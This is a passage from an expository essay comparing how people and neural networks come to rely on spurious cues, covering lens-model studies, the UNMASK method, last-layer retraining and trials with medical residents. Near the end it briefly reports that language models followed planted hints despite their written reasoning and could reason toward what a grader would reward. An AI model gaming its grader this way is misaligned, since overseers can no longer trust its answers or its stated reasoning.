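
Another method works on ordinary cases and needs no altered ones. The psychologist Egon Brunswik described judgement as seeing the world through a lens of imperfect cues, and others later turned this into an equation. Researchers ask a person to judge many cases with known outcomes. They then fit two linear regressions on the same cues, one that predicts the outcomes and one that predicts the person's judgements. The equation is

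r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- *r* is accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
- *Re* is how predictable the outcomes are, measured by the correlation between them and the first regression's predictions.
- *Rs* is how consistent the person is, measured by the correlation between the judgements and the second regression's predictions.
- *G* is how well the person's use of the cues matches their real value, measured by the correlation between the two regressions' predictions.
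- *C* is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It can be above zero if the person uses a valid cue that the researchers left out, or combines cues in a useful way that a weighted sum can't express.

If *Re* is 0.8, *Rs* is 0.9, *C* is 0 and *G* is 0.95, accuracy is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.68. If *G* drops to 0.3 in a new setting and nothing else changes, accuracy falls to 0.22. The person is as consistent as before and the outcomes are as predictable, but the weights the person gives the cues no longer suit the setting.

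The equation therefore helps to distinguish reliance on a spurious cue from a lack of experience. A doctor who guesses becomes less consistent, which lowers *Rs*. If *G* stayed at 0.95, *Rs* would have to fall to 0.28 to produce the same accuracy of 0.22. When a doctor applies an old rule, *Rs* stays high and *G* falls instead.

Suppose the ward doctor gives the rash three times as much weight as a second sign, and the two signs are uncorrelated. *G* is then the sum of each of the doctor's weights times the corresponding real weight, divided by the product of the lengths of the two sets of weights. The length of a set is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. In the table, *Rs* is always 0.9 and *C* is always 0.

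| Setting | Real weight of the rash | Real weight of the second sign | *Re* | *G* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Clinic where only the second sign matters, and matters more | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Clinic where only the second sign matters, as much as before | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Clinic where the rash has reversed | −0.64 | 0.48 | 0.80 | −0.57 | −0.41 |

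In the third row, *Re* falls as well, because a useful cue is gone and nothing has replaced it. Even an equally consistent doctor with perfect weights would reach only 0.43 there, so the old rule did not cause the whole drop.

Researchers can apply the same equation to a network by treating its outputs as judgements. For both people and networks, the regression shows which weights would reproduce the judgements, but not how the learner makes those judgements. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (2026) similarly criticises this approach for modelling achievement but not the process behind it.

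#### What lens studies have found

Karelaia and Hogarth combined about five decades of this research in *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), which covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. They found that people's judgements were fairly accurate on average, and that people performed similarly in noisy and predictable tasks once the analysis adjusted for predictability.

An earlier version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), covers 259 tasks from 78 papers. Average accuracy was 0.55, with a *G* of 0.81, an *Rs* of 0.80 and an *Re* of 0.79. People matched the cues' real value less well when there were more than three cues (0.71, compared with 0.88). They improved most when researchers told them how the cues related to the outcome. Learning only the outcomes gave no clear benefit.

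After adjusting for task difficulty, Karelaia and Hogarth found no effect of expertise on *G* or accuracy, though experts were more consistent. Experts had a lower average *G* than novices before the adjustment (0.68 against 0.83), but their tasks were harder, so the difference doesn't show that expertise leads people to misuse cues. Experts had a higher *C* (0.17 against 0.03), so they may have used valid information that was missing from the researchers' list of cues.

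Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) found much the same in a later analysis, *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, which included only tasks without feedback and corrected for measurement error. Accuracy was 0.47 for experts and 0.46 for students. These are averages over different tasks, so they don't show that a student could replace a doctor.

High values of *G* don't rule out spurious cues, because most of these studies measured people in a single setting. The ward doctor's *G* is 0.95 on the ward, but researchers would have to measure it again in the clinic to expose the rash as a spurious cue.

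In *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*, Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013) asked 97 nurses and student nurses to judge whether patients were at risk of suddenly getting worse. Everyone judged the same 25 cases twice, first on paper and about a week later with a computerised dummy that breathed and moaned, with a monitor beside it. Accuracy was 0.55 on paper and 0.50 with the dummy. *G* fell from 0.72 to 0.69, and consistency hardly changed.

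Yang and colleagues conclude that the nurses used the vital signs less well with the dummy, but the evidence for this is weak. The fall in *G* was of borderline statistical significance, and by a rough calculation from the averages it accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.05 drop in accuracy. The study changed how the cues looked and sounded, but they predicted the same outcomes in both settings, so it did not test what happens when a cue stops working. The results do suggest that tests on paper may make nurses look slightly better than they are at the bedside.

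### Searching for cues that nobody suspected

All these methods start from a cue that someone has thought of. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, used a neural network to look for new ones. They used records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to study how judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. A network given only the defendants' mug shots could account for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions.

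The mug shots account for up to half of the variation that can be predicted, not half of all the variation in decisions. If everything on record could predict 20% of the variation, for example, the mug shots would predict up to 10%. That is still a surprisingly large share for a photograph.

A network's prediction doesn't show which features of the face matter. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* therefore lets people interact with the network and describe the patterns it has found. This showed that being "well-groomed" and being "heavy-faced" both predict the decisions.

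The network's only input is the face, so this test removes everything except the suspected cue. Judges, however, may respond to something that correlates with a well-groomed face, such as a defendant's manner in court. To test whether judges use the face itself, researchers could give them identical case files with different photographs.

Even then, the face would be a spurious cue only if it failed to predict what judges are supposed to predict, such as whether a defendant will flee. That is hard to check because judges see outcomes only for the defendants they release, just as the manager sees only the people hired.

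#### UNMASK

For programs that classify text, researchers have automated both the search and the check. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied a task in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote many of the sentences for pay, and they tended to use words like "never" when asked for a contradiction. A program can therefore do quite well by looking for such words. UNMASK works in four steps:

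1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false.
2. The code runs on the labelled examples. A pattern survives if it predicts a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. The researchers look at examples where the pattern points to the wrong label. If the program chooses that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent, the pattern goes on to the last step.
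4. A language model edits the text to remove the pattern while keeping the relationship between the sentences, and a different model checks the edit. If the program then becomes less confident in the label the pattern suggests, it was using the pattern.

Ten patterns survived the second step. The last step confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa only six, although both of these older language models had trained on the same sentences. In one of the strongest patterns, the first sentence contained a word like "always" and the second a word like "never", and the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high as otherwise. Counting patterns in the data alone would have ranked this one among the most likely spurious cues, but neither model used it, since removing it had no reliable effect.

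UNMASK also found patterns in two collections of film reviews that predicted whether a review was favourable. It could test 13 of them with edits, and the program relied on none. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since words of praise are part of what makes a review favourable. But the result doesn't show that the program ignores such words, because the edits kept each review's opinion and the program could use the other words that expressed it.

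UNMASK's search found cues that people had already identified by hand. Human labellers had marked mentions of eight groups of people in a collection of online comments used for abuse detection. Without seeing those labels, UNMASK found patterns for six of the groups, while a simple ranking of single words found only insults.

UNMASK can find only patterns that fit in a short piece of code, so it misses topic and style. In a check of 100 accepted edits, six had not kept the right answer. When several patterns occur together, the edit removes them all, so the measured effect of one may include the effects of others.

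#### Listening for the cue

Bolaños and colleagues had planted the cues in their recordings, so they could check whether a search would find them. They silenced short stretches of each clip to find the ones the network relied on. They then ran six sound-description models on those stretches and used a language model to find recurring descriptions. They kept a description if at least three of the six models agreed on it.

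Four of the five networks had learned to use the accompanying sound, and the search identified it for three of them, such as the laughter in the applause clips. For birds, the search reported only a "continuous sound", not wind. It also reported crowd noise for applause in the network trained without laughter. The researchers hadn't planted that cue, but most of those clips did contain crowds.

Comparing explanations across many clips makes a recurring cue easier to notice than examining them one at a time. But someone still has to decide whether the cue is spurious. Crowd noise, for example, is a reasonable sign of applause in a theatre, but less so in a football stadium.

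*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes other searches that rely on shortcuts being easier to learn than core cues. Researchers train a deliberately limited network, which should learn little except the shortcut. Its errors are therefore likely to be cases where the shortcut misleads. This can fail if the core cue is just as easy to learn, or if the data contain no cases where the shortcut misleads.

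### Why people are harder to test

A network can be tested on a million altered pictures, but people get bored and remember the originals. Yang and colleagues showed the nurses only 25 cases, partly to avoid boredom and learning. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected in 2007, the average person made 88 judgements.

Testing a person on so few cases makes it hard to measure how much they rely on a cue. Suppose changing a detail alters 10% of a doctor's answers. A researcher who tests 40 pairs of cases would expect four changed answers, and the estimated rate would have a standard error of nearly five percentage points. The doctor might also answer differently when shown the same case twice, so the test should include some identical pairs to measure how often that happens. For a network tested on a million pairs, the standard error would be 0.03 points, and most image classifiers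 give the same answer every time to the same picture.

Researchers can keep a person's memory of earlier cases from affecting the results by comparing groups, as Nisbett and Wilson did, but they then learn little about any one expert. They can also disguise the repeated cases or leave time between them.

If every patient with the disease has both a rash and a fever, and nobody else has either, a regression can't show which sign the doctor uses, no matter how many cases it includes. Researchers would have to find a patient with a rash and no fever, or invent one. Strong correlations cause trouble even when they aren't perfect. The vital signs of the nurses' patients were so closely correlated that the researchers left one of the five, level of consciousness, out of the analysis.

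## Do the same remedies work on people and networks?

If the same change in training helps both people and networks, their failures are more likely to share a cause. Better examples help almost any learner, so improvement from them is weak evidence of a shared cause. A remedy that only changes how learners weigh the cues they can already detect gives stronger evidence, because it works only if the core cue is among them.

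### Better examples

The simplest remedy for a network is to balance its training data so that the spurious cue no longer predicts the answer. In Waterbirds, a balanced set contains at most 224 of the 4,795 training pictures, because the rarest group has only 56. Even so, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for training on a balanced set and 74.9% for training on all the pictures. Networks in these tests are usually pretrained on ImageNet, which may be why so few pictures are enough.

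Removing the cue from the training pictures helped much less. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on birds against plain grey and tested it on birds with scenery. It got 75.2% right in the worst group, hardly more than the 73.8% of a network trained with the usual misleading scenery. A network trained on pictures whose scenery matched the bird only half the time reached 91.9%. The grey pictures gave the first network no chance to learn that scenery doesn't matter, and the unfamiliar scenery in the test may also have lowered its accuracy.

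People also seem to need cases in which the cue fails. In the experiments with cartoon bugs, both people and networks learned exceptions better when the exceptions were added gradually. But more varied examples don't help if the cue works in all of them, as catering to a grader's preference does in every task an agent is trained on.

A simulation can give people experience that their work doesn't provide. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) let people watch simulated outcomes one after another before they judged probabilities. In the earlier example of a test for a disease that 1% of people have, someone who watches a long series of simulated patients with positive results will see that only about one in 12 is ill, without calculating anything. Hogarth and colleagues report that people with this kind of experience confidently gave quite accurate answers to problems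 that people usually get wrong.

The simulation has to represent the target setting. One based on the ward's records would confirm the ward doctor's rule about the rash and leave the doctor just as confident. Whoever builds the simulation needs to know how the rash behaves in the clinic, though the doctor doesn't.

### New weights for the same cues

Group-robust training, which Sagawa and colleagues developed, keeps all the pictures but minimises the average loss in the worst group instead of the average over all cases:

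group-robust loss = max over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*)

The simplest version failed because a large network can memorise its training pictures, which leaves almost no loss to correct even in the worst group. The method worked once the researchers stopped training early or penalised large weights more heavily than usual, raising worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

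Last-layer retraining changes much less of the network. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks normally, then replaced the last layer with one trained on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. The table shows accuracy in the worst group, then average accuracy in the usual mix of cases.

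| Task and spurious cue | Ordinary training | Group-robust training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 74.9% / 98.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
| Blond hair (sex) | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences (words like "never") | 65.9% / 82.8% | 77.7% / 81.4% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
| Abusive comments (mentions of social groups) | 55.6% / 92.1% | 69.9% / 88.9% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

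The two methods raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 42 points and lowered average accuracy by about 1 to 5 points. Some loss is expected because the spurious cue is useful in the usual mix and the network now relies on it less. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on where the network will be used. If a new site has the usual mix of bird pictures plus extra pictures from the ordinary network's worst group, the retrained network is more accurate overall once the extra pictures exceed about 18% of the total, and perhaps at a lower share.

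The success of last-layer retraining suggests that the networks had learned the core cue but given it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the scenery in the test pictures with plain grey. The network trained with the usual scenery then got 93.7% right in the worst group. Even a network trained without any pictures of birds against the wrong background got 94%, compared with 38.4% when the scenery was present.

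Retraining doesn't always recover the core cue. In another test, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a harder image below, such as a car or a truck. When the digit always matched the label in training, networks relied on it completely and got 0% accuracy in the worst group. Retraining could still recover the core cue if the lower image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When the digit was wrong in 1% of the training pictures, retraining worked well for all three types of lower image. A core cue can therefore be missing from a network's features, not just underweighted, especially if it is complicated and the spurious cue has no exceptions.

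Retraining the last layer also only partly reduced the preference for texture. Retraining that layer on repainted pictures raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76% to 65% with last-layer retraining and to 60% with full training. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it could help the worst group but left networks susceptible to spurious cues.

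A remedy doesn't always reduce ordinary accuracy. When Filiot and colleagues raised the Robustness Index of ten pathology models by training them further, all ten also improved on a set of diagnostic and prognostic tasks, and their average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6. One model did slightly worse on a different set of tasks. The result probably differs from Waterbirds because traces of a scanner or stain were mostly a nuisance in these tasks, whereas using the background raises a network's average accuracy on Waterbirds.

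### Doctors who learned which findings matter

Retraining the last layer has a human parallel in a hospital study. In the mid-1980s, residents at a small rural hospital sent 90% of their patients with suspected acute heart disease to the coronary care unit, although only 22% turned out to have had a heart attack. The others could have had an ordinary bed with a heart monitor. Lee Green and David Mehr tried to reduce unnecessary admissions with a pocket card that gave the probability of acute heart disease from seven findings, such as chest pain and certain changes in the electrocardiogram.

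*What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997) reports a year-long trial in which residents had the cards only in alternate weeks. The cards made no clear difference. Residents sent 57% of patients to the unit in weeks with the cards and 53% in weeks without them. Both rates were far below the earlier 90%, but the drop had come before anyone received a card. Green had described the method at a staff conference in November 1987.

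| Period | Patients | Sent to the coronary care unit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1984 to September 1985, before the talk | 108 | 90% |
| January to June 1988, after the talk | 50 | 56% |
| July 1988 to June 1989, cards in alternate weeks | 89 | 54% |
| July to December 1989, after the cards | 45 | 64% |

The residents became more selective without missing more heart attacks. In interviews, they couldn't recall the probabilities on the card, but they could recall the findings they were based on. That may have been enough, because counting the findings and sending anyone with more than two to the unit would have worked about as well as the card. Green and Mehr suggest that the talk drew the residents' attention to findings that predict heart disease and away from others that only seem to.

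The residents could presumably already take a history and read an electrocardiogram. If so, they learned to give more weight to cues they could already detect, much as the retrained networks did. This is better evidence of a shared cause than the benefits of balanced data or simulation, but the study had no control group, and the residents had changed during the two years between the first two periods. However, private doctors at the same hospital kept sending most of their patients to the unit, which makes it less likely that a general trend explains the results.

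The talk may also not account for all of the improvement. Hagen (1997) notes in *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units* that the residents also got informal feedback on their decisions for months. Nobody recorded which findings the residents had relied on before. Those findings may never have predicted heart attacks anywhere. If so, the residents were relying on a mistaken belief, like the link between eyes and suspicion that the Chapmans studied.

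### Training on diseases that look alike

Randomised trials give stronger evidence that doctors can learn to resist a misleading cue. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020), Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues gave 91 residents in Brazil a two-hour exercise on diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. For each case, the residents listed the findings for and against several possible diagnoses, identified those that distinguished the diseases, and compared their lists with experts' answers.

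A week later, the residents read a case of either viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea. They then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled the case they had just read but had a different diagnosis, and three came from the other group of diseases. The table shows the average score, where 1 is perfect. Each resident had trained on only one of the two groups of diseases, so the table also shows which cases the training covered.

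| Residents' training | Cases resembling the one they had just read | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same group of diseases as the case they had just read | 0.40 (covered by training) | 0.36 (not covered) |
| The other group | 0.24 (not covered) | 0.41 (covered) |

Training improved residents' scores by 0.16 on cases that resembled the one they had just read. On the other cases, the difference was 0.05 and could easily have been due to chance. The training therefore seems to have protected residents from the misleading resemblance more than it improved their diagnoses in general. It also reduced how often they repeated the earlier diagnosis, from 0.60 to 0.30 times per three cases.

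A second study, *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020), tested whether it matters most that doctors know the findings that distinguish similar diseases. It measured this knowledge in 62 Dutch medical residents by asking them to decide quickly whether a finding belonged to a disease. Across four cases that resembled earlier ones, the less knowledgeable half repeated the earlier diagnosis 0.97 times on average, and the more knowledgeable half 0.35 times. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so the two halves may have differed in other ways. But together with the trial, the result suggests that people rely less on a spurious cue when they have a strong core cue to use instead.

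This resembles the networks trained with a few exceptions, where a new last layer could use the core cue. But the residents' training explained what separates the diseases and took only a few cases, while a network has to find those features from labelled examples.

### Slower reasoning

Taking more time might help when a misleading diagnosis comes to mind quickly. In an earlier experiment by Mamede's group, *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), 36 residents first diagnosed eight cases quickly. Four resembled cases they had seen shortly before but had different diagnoses. The residents then went through those four again, systematically checking the findings. The table shows the average score out of four.

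| Residents | Other cases, quickly | Misleading cases, quickly | Misleading cases, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second year | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

Only the second-year residents scored lower on the misleading cases than on the others, much as a resemblance misled residents but not students in the electrocardiogram study. Reflection closed three-quarters of this gap. But it also helped the first-year residents, whom the resemblance had not misled, and the residents didn't reflect on the other cases. Reflection may therefore improve any difficult diagnosis rather than specifically reduce reliance on a misleading cue.

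Reflection also takes time. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), Steven Pauker and John Wong argue that doctors can use it only selectively, and that the study doesn't show how they would recognise the cases that need it. The ward doctor would have the same difficulty, because nothing about the rash suggests a second look. According to the Brazilian trial's review of earlier work, courses on reasoning and its pitfalls made doctors more aware of biases but mostly didn't make their diagnoses more accurate.

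Extra time may not help without the right knowledge. In the Dutch study, residents spent about 79 seconds on cases that resembled earlier ones, compared with about 76 on other cases. More and less knowledgeable residents took equally long, but only the more knowledgeable ones resisted the earlier diagnosis.

Other mistakes may come from stopping too soon. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 students cases that contained a striking but misleading finding. They measured reading time to tell whether students settled on a diagnosis too early, which should take less time than usual, or were torn between competing diagnoses, which should take more. They concluded that the students had settled too early. Slowing down should help most with such errors, provided the students know what else to look for.

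#### Step-by-step reasoning in language models

Language models can still rely on spurious cues when they write out their reasoning. In the experiments with hints, the models wrote out their reasoning and still often switched to the hinted answers. A model can even use its reasoning to exploit a cue, for example by working out what its grader would reward.

These results don't show whether the models would have relied more on the cues without reasoning. To find out, researchers have to give the same model the same cases with and without the cue, and with and without reasoning. Suppose the cue lowers accuracy from 70% to 50% without reasoning and from 85% to 65% with it. The drop is 20 points either way, so reasoning has made the model more accurate but no less dependent on the cue. The residents' reflection could have had the same effect.

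Cases written to mislead doctors would suit such a test. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* compares ChatGPT with 265 residents on 42 cases from five experiments on bias. In one experiment, residents were less accurate when a case contained a striking but irrelevant finding. Testing a model on cases with and without such findings, with its reasoning switched on and off, would show whether reasoning reduces their effect on its accuracy.

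### When nobody has named the cue

The most successful remedies for networks require someone to identify the spurious cue first. Group-robust training needs every training case labelled for the cue, such as the image background. Last-layer retraining needs these labels only for its small balanced set. The extra training for pathology models targeted known differences between scanners and stains. Training that penalises a shortcut, such as an agent's unnecessary web searches, also requires someone to have identified the shortcut.

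Some methods try to identify the exceptions automatically. One trains a network, treats its errors as likely exceptions, and gives those cases more weight when training a second network. Its accuracy in the worst group was 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on blond hair. But it still used cases with labelled cues to choose its settings, and Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods in this field do the same.

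Another method, automatic feature reweighting, applies the idea to the last layer. It gives each case in a new set a weight proportional to e^(−*γp*), where *p* is the probability that the original network gave to the labelled answer and *γ* is a number researchers choose. If *γ* is 4, a case with a *p* of 0.1 counts about 34 times as much as one with a *p* of 0.98. Cases in which the spurious cue misleads tend to have a low *p*, so they gain influence without anyone having to identify them. Mislabelled cases would gain influence too, because they also tend to have a low *p*.

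In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training and the retraining of the last layer. Retraining gave significant gains only when its data was better balanced than the original training set. Earlier researchers had reported gains with equally unbalanced data, but their retraining data was actually better balanced, their comparison network was weaker, or their method gave rare cases more weight.

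The parallel with the coronary-care residents is limited. A network may already detect the core cue, but a new last layer will still rely on the old cue unless that cue is unreliable in its training examples. Making the groups exactly equal in size isn't always best either. Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on the sentence-pair task fell as the groups approached equal size.

Invariance methods instead look for cues that predict equally well in several environments, such as different hospitals. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes invariant risk minimisation as an early example. Suppose the background indicates the right animal in 99% of pictures at one site and 85% at another, while shape does so in 90% at both. If a network can use only one cue, ordinary training selects the background, which is right 92% of the time on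 average. An invariance method should select shape, which lowers average accuracy at these sites by two percentage points but protects against the background being less reliable at new ones.

An invariance method can work without anyone naming the background as a spurious cue, but how often the background predicts the right label has to differ between the sites. If it did so in 95% of pictures at both, the method would have no basis for rejecting it. The method also needs labels showing which site each case came from, unless it divides the data into environments itself, as EIIL does. Results have been mixed. In the *OoD-Bench* comparison, which included invariance methods, most methods helped with at most one kind of shift.

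The exercise for the Brazilian residents taught the findings that separate the diseases, so it could help no matter which earlier patient came to mind, and nobody had to predict the spurious cue. But it needed experts who already knew those findings, and the researchers expect its protection to be limited to the diseases it covers and to need renewing.
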